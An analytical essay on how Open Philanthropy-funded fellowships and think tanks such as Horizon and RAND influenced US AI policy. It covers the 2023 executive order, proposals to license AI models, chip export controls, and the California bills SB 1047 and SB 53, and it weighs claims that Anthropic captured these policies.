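The fellowship started inside Open Philanthropy, which advertised it in 2021 as a way for people who knew about AI or biotechnology to spend up to two years working on policy in Washington. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the first round as a consultant. He had helped to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, and had worked for a few months as a contractor for OpenAI. In 2022 he co-founded a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took over the programme.

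Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort and published the names of all 15 fellows with their hosts. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies, including the Defense Department's policy office, and two to Congress. Of the two in Congress, one worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and the other for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The funding averaged about $191,000 per fellow, though part of it paid for training and other running costs.

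A year later the programme had a much stronger presence in the Senate. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Horizon fellows worked for Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, relied on most for AI legislation. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license advanced AI. Current or former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two important committees.

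Zwetsloot described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon picks the fellows and trains them part-time for about ten weeks. Fellows and potential hosts then interview each other, and either side can say no. If they agree, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work, and the fellow and host decide what the work is. Most fellows in 2023 earned a base salary of $105,000.

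Horizon says it does not direct anyone to a particular office. That is probably true in the sense that nobody gets an order, but fellows do get help with their search. In the programme's first year, Open Philanthropy promised them one-on-one help identifying suitable hosts and introductions to the hiring managers on their shortlists. People who help write a shortlist have some influence over where a fellow works, even though the senator makes the final choice.

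Politico gave the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these arrangements. The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits for a limited time, while the home organisation keeps paying them. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, which Senator Ted Cruz complained about in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot easily count them. The Act mainly covers executive agencies, though, and House and Senate offices take fellows under their own ethics rules.

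### What Open Philanthropy looked for in applicants

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagreed about them. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon had its own legal entity.

The recruitment notices are hard to reconcile with this. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would help grow the community of people working where US policy overlapped with its own "longtermism-motivated work". (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now.) Apart from seniority, the first quality it wanted in applicants was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". For the second cohort, in 2022, it dropped the word "longtermist"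 but still asked for alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Those placements were due to begin in 2023, so many of the fellows whom Politico found in the Senate were probably recruited through that notice.

Politico had found a milder document, which Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, the funder invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but also praised ideological diversity and said it did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023, this language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

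The milder document can be reconciled with the denials, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and conclude that other people exaggerate it. "Alignment with priorities" is harder to reconcile with them, because an applicant who cared mostly about biased hiring software would have started at a disadvantage. The most likely reading is that the first two rounds favoured people with the funder's outlook and that the later denials were, at best, incomplete.

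But that outlook was worry about catastrophe. None of the notices lists sympathy with Anthropic or any other company as a criterion, and people who find advanced AI alarming often want to restrain the companies that build it.

### Who do the fellows work for?

Tim Stretton, who directed congressional oversight work at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain, and that the AI industry was in effect "inserting its staffers into Congress". His rule would apply even if no one had misbehaved, just as a judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside however fair-minded she is. Open Philanthropy's programme page listed drafting legislation among a congressional fellow's tasks.

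Stretton's second claim, that the fellows were the industry's staffers, goes further than the evidence supports. Open Philanthropy's main donors held shares in one AI company, and Open Philanthropy had given a grant to another. These ties are a conflict of interest worth disclosing, but they do not make a nonprofit's fellows employees of the industry.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the money came from, and compared it to a hypothetical pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts on Capitol Hill through a foundation that looked independent. The suspicion of deliberate concealment is fairly weak, because Open Philanthropy had published the first cohort's names and Horizon had put fellows' biographies online.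 Still, an aide in another office would have had to trace the connection from the fellow to Horizon, then to Open Philanthropy, and then to the donors' shares in Anthropic. Zwetsloot hurt his case by not answering Politico's question about how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Heinrich's spokesperson replied that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Blumenthal's said the senator made his own decisions. Any office would say this, but Congress does work this way, and a senator can ignore a fellow's draft. A busy senior aide is less likely to notice what a fellow has left out, though, especially when nobody else in the office understands the subject.

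Zwetsloot also said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policy outcomes. That would stop a crude attempt to buy a clause in a bill, but not the subtler pressure of fellows' hopes for their next job. In its 2022 notice, Open Philanthropy expected some fellows to move on to AI governance work at technology firms or EA organisations, and wrote that continuing social ties would be important. A fellow with those plans has a reason not to annoy the people who fund the field. It is unknown how often this has changed anyone's advice, and Politico did not report a case.

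### RAND's licensing proposal

RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House and joined Anthropic's trust, a role RAND said it had reviewed for conflicts of interest. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND hosted Horizon fellows.

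RAND as a whole did not depend on this money, since it takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from the US government. By contrast, Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, giving it $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. Within RAND, the people who worked on catastrophic AI risk would have depended on Open Philanthropy's money most, and they are the people Politico wrote about.

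On 19 April 2023 one of them, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established. The plan proposed licensing advanced AI to "constrain the proliferation" of the most powerful systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document, and his name, off the public internet.

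RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the proposal was not final. That explanation is awkward because 40 staffers had already seen the document. Think tank researchers routinely send drafts to Congress, and much of the advice legislators get is private. But readers of a public paper could have asked who paid for the author's work, and most people who might have objected to this plan did not know it existed.

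Alstott had probably reached his view before the first grant arrived. Although the email went out in the same month as the grant, it takes a long time to write a detailed proposal and show it to 40 people. Open Philanthropy may well have chosen RAND because Matheny and Alstott already thought this way.

Hiday said the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Rules like these can protect a researcher's conclusions, but they have much less effect on which questions get studied. A grant for work on advanced AI risk pays for research on that subject, so a think tank that receives several such grants will have more to tell Congress about catastrophe than about biased software.

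### RAND and the executive order

Alstott's plan did not become law, but RAND had more success with the White House. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters.

That December, Politico reported that RAND staff, including Alstott, had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October that the organisation's work had contributed to new export controls and an important presidential action due the following week. A Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*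 (2023), described a wave of concern within RAND about its ties to the funding network.

RAND said that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and that sharing research with policymakers is a think tank's job. An AI researcher who spoke to Politico, and whom Liberty Nation quotes, objected that an organisation gives technical assistance when it helps officials draft their own priorities, but becomes an "influence operation" when it proposes the key provisions itself. The distinction is useful, though by this standard a lot of ordinary think tank work would also count as an influence operation.

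Cruz took up the story in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. The overlap fits Politico's account well, but it would also be expected if many specialists were recommending the same measures, or if Alstott already knew what the White House was planning.

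The letter is less reliable about who stood to benefit. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but its money came mainly from a Facebook fortune. He wrote that Matheny was one of Anthropic's trustees, but Matheny had left that role nine months earlier. He also cited Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct who had sat on OpenAI's board, as a link to OpenAI. She lost that seat after voting to remove the company's chief executive, so her position at RAND is weak evidence that RAND served OpenAI's interests.

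Cruz had asked four agencies that July to name any AI staff they had borrowed from outside. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he argued that outsiders may have done the work, because the government had hired only 150 people for AI roles but finished every task the order required by April. But existing civil servants could have done it instead. His question was reasonable, and he could not look up the answer because nobody was required to report these arrangements.

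Democrats had doubts about RAND too. In late December 2023, Politico reported that leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee had written to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, about a plan to fund outside research on AI safety. RAND was the expected recipient. The lawmakers objected to the lack of an open competition and questioned the quality of much research in the field. A Horizon fellow had been working on AI for the committee that autumn, which suggests that hosting a fellow did not stop the committee from scrutinizing Open Philanthropy's other grantees.

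### Would licences have helped Anthropic?

Deborah Raji warned that licences would entrench the leading companies. Levine replied that start-ups would be exempt, but he and Raji were talking about different start-ups. Suppose the law requires a licence for any model that costs more than $100 million to train. A company whose model cost $20 million doesn't need one, as Levine said. If it does well and wants to train a $150 million model, it must apply for a licence that its larger rivals already hold, and wait while a regulator decides. The rule starts to hurt a newcomer just as it becomes a serious competitor, and Levine did not answer that part of Raji's argument.

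This would protect whichever company was ahead when licensing began, which in 2023 was OpenAI. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Anthropic was expecting up to $4 billion from Amazon and discussing another $2 billion with Google and other investors. Licences would have protected Anthropic from smaller firms and makers of open-weight models, which would have struggled with any rule meant to limit proliferation. But they could also have made it harder for Anthropic to overtake OpenAI. Anthropic has grown so much since then that a law that kept the companies in their 2023 positions might have cost its shareholders a great deal, although nobody could have known that at the time.

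The companies' public positions fit this reading. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them on Twitter in June 2023. Alstott and Matheny both argued for licences that year, Matheny before the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. So did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded with a grant in 2020. On licensing, the main regulatory question of 2023, researchers funded by Open Philanthropy were closer to OpenAI than to Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's donors held shares.

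The obvious explanation is that Clark and Alstott disagreed. A critic could answer that the tweet did Clark no harm and that a clever company would let think tanks do its unpopular lobbying, but nobody has produced the private evidence required to support this theory. The public had little to go on besides the tweet, because Anthropic would not discuss its policy goals on the record with Politico.

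Congress never passed the licensing plan that Blumenthal drew up with Senator Josh Hawley. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how IBM and Meta led a loose campaign against strict rules in 2024, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. By then Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once been "freaked out" by advanced AI, was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

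The executive order did take effect, but it required reports, not licences. Its threshold for models, 10^26 computing operations in training, was high enough to exempt start-ups, as Levine had described. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any advantage Anthropic gained from 15 months of reporting duties must have been tiny, since its main American rivals had the same duties.

### Export controls

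Controls on selling advanced chips to China are a better candidate for a policy that helped Anthropic, because they hold back Chinese competitors and Anthropic has lobbied for them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that Matheny, while working at the White House, had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip restrictions. CSET depended on Open Philanthropy's funding at the time, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration.

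The details weaken the charge. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The administration announced its first major chip controls in October 2022, when Anthropic had no product on the market, and the Anthropic letter the newspaper cites dates from 2025. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his opinions.

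Horizon fellows have also worked on export controls. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, "supported export controls," according to Horizon's profile of her. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a fellow in his office when it drafted letters with Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

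Even if the fellow wrote all of it, Anthropic would have shared the benefit with OpenAI, Google and every other large American buyer of chips. Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers. Many legislators in both parties already wanted tighter controls for military reasons, so it is hard to say what one fellow could have added.

### Technology companies pay for fellows too

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress for 50 years, had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The five companies supplied about 35% of the programme's funding, which made the arrangement in one respect more direct than Horizon's. Two of the fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already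 had Horizon fellows.

The idea for the fellowships came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies he hoped would pay. The fellows were at work by October. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows.

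Open Philanthropy defended Horizon in almost the same words. Stretton objected to both programmes, which was consistent. If anything, the conflict of interest at AAAS was clearer, because companies that would have to obey the new laws were helping to pay the people who might draft them. Open Philanthropy's donors had a stake in one such company but had promised to give the profits away. On the other hand, five competing companies want different things from Congress, so a funder with a single view of AI risk can have a more consistent influence.

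Levine and Zwetsloot had cited AAAS and TechCongress, an older programme, as proof that outside fellowships were normal. TechCongress is a good example of a cautious programme, since it takes no corporate money and its founder, Travis Moore, treats it as a red flag when an applicant wants to work only on AI. But neither programme is a fully independent comparison. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for its AI fellows, and the grant records in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* also show $240,000 for TechCongress and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, which has paid for technology staff in federal agencies.

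Private funding of government staff is older than the argument about Anthropic. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed reports that the charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Companies also have simpler ways to influence policy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times what the first Horizon cohort cost. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

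Congressional offices accept such help because Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays its staff poorly, though this doesn't excuse Horizon. In 2020, TechCongress received seven offers for each of its fellows. Moore said about two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third can. He founded TechCongress after working as a congressional aide, when nobody in the building could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill and he had to ask a big technology company.

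### Horizon since 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly. In an early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate*, it reported placing more than 80 fellows since 2022 and said it was preparing another 35, its largest cohort yet. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. The Horizon Fellowship has since recruited for 2027, with pay from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

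Horizon also has more donors, though it is hard to tell how independent of Moskovitz and Tuna it has become. Tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds for clients they don't have to name publicly. Some of that money may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

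The fellowship does not now appear to favour Democrats, and it may never have done so. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others have gone to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Some have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation, which suggests that the programme does not demand loyalty to a doctrine.

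Evidence of what the fellows have achieved is still mostly anecdotal. The closest thing to an evaluation is *Horizon Institute for Public Service* by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and people who work in policy, and found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Its case for giving to Horizon includes a remark by Cruz that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge examined whether the fellowship launches careers, but not whether fellows changed any legislation, or in whose favour.

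No one seems to have published a study of whether fellows change their offices' work on AI. Comparing offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because a senator who already cares about AI is more likely to ask for one. Since more offices want fellows than can get them, a researcher could instead compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that made an offer to a fellow who went elsewhere, and look at the bills, amendments and hearing questions each produced on AI over the next two years. Horizon would have to share its records of who made offers to whom.

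## Two California bills on which Anthropic and funded groups can be compared

Two California bills allow a fuller comparison of Anthropic's positions with those of funded groups than the 2023 licensing debate did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Groups linked to the safety funding network sponsored both bills, which in California means they helped shape them and campaigned for them. Anthropic stated its views on both bills in writing.

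| Date | The sponsoring groups | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July 2024 | Campaigning for SB 1047 | Does not support it as written and lists the changes it wants |
| 21 August 2024 | Still in favour after the Assembly softens the bill | Thinks the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but is "not certain" |
| 9 July 2025 | In favour of SB 53, which its author expands that day | Has not yet endorsed it |
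| 8 September 2025 | Still in favour | Endorses it |

### Who wrote SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the early text, names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

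The Action Fund has the best-documented tie to Open Philanthropy. It is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the news site Pirate Wires (2024). Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said its founders created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help that charities can give only within limits. Calvin said Wiener published a statement of intent in 2023, asked the sponsors to help develop it, and made the final decisions with his staff. Pirate Wires said the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name".

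The charge fits the other two sponsors less well. Teenagers founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, to give young people a voice on AI. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that works on broader economic issues. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, credits that group's parent organisation with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford to rent enough chips. A company that wanted to shut out small competitors would have had little reason to ask for such a cluster. Both groups' funding is less widely reported than the Center's, so it is harder to tell how much either depended on the network.

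The early bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any model of similar ability. Before training one, the developer had to either certify under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous capabilities, or adopt a long list of safeguards. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates and issue standards.

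The final version, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, applied only if the training run also cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A company's revenue did not affect whether the bill applied. Developers had to write and publish a safety plan, test for "critical harm" (mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from certain causes), hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The penalty for a violation that hurt someone or created an imminent danger could reach 10% of the cost of the training run, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a covered model trained from scratch, those limits were at least $10 million and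 $30 million.

### Anthropic's two letters

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It agreed that companies should have safety plans and be honest about them, but objected to the state punishing a company for an inadequate plan before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that officials who had never built an advanced model might require the wrong ones. It proposed letting companies write their own plans and holding them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

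In the letter, Anthropic also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove rules on how cloud companies set prices and check their customers, narrow whistleblower protections, and give companies 15 days to report an incident. Anthropic promised to support the bill if it got every change, but said it "may or may not" do so if it got only some.

Anthropic got some of the changes it requested. The Assembly dropped the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rules, limited penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and made the quality of a safety plan relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the protection for contractors who report problems. A new Board of Frontier Models and an existing state agency took over some of the division's powers.

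Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom on 21 August, in a letter signed by Dario Amodei. The company placed the new text "halfway" between its own version and the original, and thought the benefits probably exceeded the costs. It still worried that the state could shape the audits and that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred. It also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, saying they had "underrated" the burden on companies until very late. The letter never asks Newsom to sign the bill, though people often count it as an endorsement.

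If Anthropic had been directing the sponsors, it could have asked in February for the text it wanted and would have had little need to fight their bill in public. The sponsors lost provisions they had campaigned for, and the bill's opponents must have found it useful that a safety-minded company declined to support a safety bill. Both points count against the idea that the quarrel was staged. The letters are much better evidence of ordinary lobbying, in which a company asks legislators to weaken a bill and partly succeeds.

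OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which counts against a second version of the charge, that it was a plot by large AI companies in general. Astral Codex Ten wrote that their opposition proved the theory of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". That goes a little too far, because one would expect three rivals to oppose a bill that favoured Anthropic alone. But Anthropic had also refused to support the bill at first. The large developer that backed it was Elon Musk's xAI.

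### Models that their makers cannot recall

The fiercest argument over SB 1047 was about open-weight models. The early text required many developers to have a "kill switch" and to consider what outside experts could do by retraining a model. Because developers cannot recall published weights, critics read this as a ban on open release. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Fortune that the requirement would wreck open-source AI. An article quoted in Astral Codex Ten called this false and pointed out that Li had founded a start-up with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm was campaigning against the bill and told Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The bill's opponents had financial ties too, sometimes more direct than the sponsors' ties to Anthropic.

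The final bill's shutdown requirement applied only to models and copies the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would have needed a way to turn off a covered model on its own machines but not on anyone else's. The campaign site *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said a developer could still publish any covered model after running safety tests and reaching a reasonable conclusion about the results.

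The rules on "derivatives", meaning copies and altered versions, were a more serious difficulty. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its tests had to allow for later changes. Anyone whose retraining crossed the thresholds of $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new model and took on these duties. Below that level, the original developer was evidently supposed to stay responsible, but the final definition was badly drafted. Read literally, it left out copies retrained for less than $10 million, the kind that worried people most.

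Open-weight developers would have found these duties harder to meet, because they have to foresee misuse before release and anyone can then try to remove the safeguards. Anthropic keeps its weights private. The liability rule it proposed in July would have applied even if "a downstream actor" had partly caused the catastrophe, which would also have threatened open-weight developers more than Anthropic.

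This is the strongest evidence for capture in the history of SB 1047. It doesn't show intent, because the same rule follows from the view that whoever builds a dangerous model should be held responsible for it. Anthropic also wouldn't have been the only company to benefit, since OpenAI and Google kept their best models private too. They opposed the bill anyway, presumably because they expected it to hurt them more than the damage to Meta would help them.

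### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was one of SB 1047's most prominent advocates and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July 2024. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded, announced its first products, which test AI models for weaknesses and protect them from misuse. Pirate Wires argued on 19 July that, because the bill would require outside audits, Hendrycks could profit from a market his own group was helping to create.

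Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like those of an accounting firm, which check whether a company did what it said it would do, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would need test results, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply. It also objected that Hendrycks called himself an adviser while the company's website listed him as a co-founder.

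On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said it took no position on the bill and would never be an auditing company. Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten valued the shares at about $20 million, though a company that has just launched is hard to price.

Pirate Wires was right that there was a conflict of interest. A law that made large developers test their models more carefully would probably have increased demand for testing tools, whoever carried out the audits. Hendrycks should have dealt with this before he testified. But he gave up the shares within a week of the article, more than two months before Newsom decided on the bill. Giving up the shares is a more complete remedy than disclosure or recusal.

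The episode provides very little evidence about Anthropic. The large AI company Hendrycks had a tie to was xAI, an Anthropic competitor that he advised on safety. If his private interests shaped the bill, they would have favoured Gray Swan or xAI. In August, Anthropic complained about provisions including the audits, which Pirate Wires thought would enrich him.

### From the veto to SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He appointed a working group to suggest a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee.

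The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and publish their own precautions and give the state evidence that they work. In July 2025 Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that idea. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project and Encode (which OpenAI later subpoenaed). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

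SB 53 creates two tiers of AI developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly tell the state about the risks of models they use internally. Only these larger developers can be fined, by up to $1 million per violation.

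The result looks a good deal like what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new regulator | New board with some powers | No new regulator |
| Companies decide what their safety plans say | Partly; plans must meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, though plans must cover ten topics |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks required | No checks |
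| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower rules that leave out contractors | Contractors included | Only employees who work on serious risks |
| Liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Quality of the plan counts in court | Nothing similar |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four days before the Assembly passed it, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A critic could say that the sponsors gave in to Anthropic. But the company's late endorsement counts against the charge that it directed the campaign. The sponsors had also tried for more than the final law contains. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes compulsory outside audits from 2030, which Anthropic's 2024 proposal had not included and which were dropped from the final law.

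Newsom is a more obvious reason for the change, because he had vetoed the stricter bill and the sponsors needed his signature. Encode said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic may have taken part in that lobbying, but companies and trade groups that wanted no state law at all also did, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

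The one request missing from SB 53 is liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". Its absence helps the company financially, and Anthropic didn't include it when listing ways the law should go further in September 2025. The company asked for more detail about tests and for regulators who could update the rules. Either its view had changed or it was settling for what could pass. In both cases, the agreement between the company and the groups in 2025 is weak evidence that one followed the other, because both had moved towards what a governor with a veto would accept.

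### Who had to comply, and at what cost

Neither bill would have applied to an ordinary start-up. Under SB 1047, a company that built an app on someone else's model, or trained a model for $20 million, would have had no developer duties. A start-up that spent $100 million on one training run would have had all of those duties, even if it had no customers.

SB 53 places fewer requirements on that company. Until its revenue passes $500 million, it has to provide little more than a basic report, honest statements and notice of serious incidents. This mostly removes the obstacle that the licences proposed in 2023 would have created for growing companies. But SB 53 has no minimum cost, so if computing becomes cheap enough that a run of 10^26 operations costs $40 million, it will cover a developer that SB 1047 would have exempted. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded the related complaint that a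 fixed computing threshold can catch routine work while missing small, efficient models that are dangerous. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

Open-weight developers do better under SB 53 as well. It has no requirement to shut down models or control derivatives, and its security rules concern unreleased weights. A small firm that retrains somebody else's open model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

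There seems to be no independent estimate of what either law would cost a company. Anthropic called safety plans a "reasonable burden" for anyone able to train a $100 million model, and described the amended SB 1047 as "likely" feasible "for companies like ours". If Anthropic wanted the law, it had an interest in saying so, though its complaints in July suggest that it didn't consider the cost trivial. If audits, tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 5% of the cost of the cheapest covered training run. This is noticeable, but unlikely to keep out a company that can spend $100 million on a single model.

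Complying with SB 53 must cost even less, especially for Anthropic. The company said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and released long reports with its models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. For Anthropic, the law mainly added the confidential summaries, incident reports and whistleblower procedures.

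This makes a small gain plausible. Anthropic said openly that without the law, competition might push companies to "dial back" their safety work. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into "a level playing field". A rival that had been saving money by publishing nothing would lose that advantage. But the saving can't have been large for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and the fine for each violation is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

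The law also works against Anthropic in one way. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company with a more detailed framework has made more commitments it can be fined for breaking. A developer that wanted to use SB 53 against its competitors would have asked for specific minimum standards that it already met and they did not.

### Since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that companies' incident reports under the law are closed to public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027, without names. Nobody outside the state government can therefore check whether Anthropic reports more or less than its rivals. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments cut the number of employees who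 qualify for whistleblower protection, which made it narrower than the campaign for the bill had suggested.

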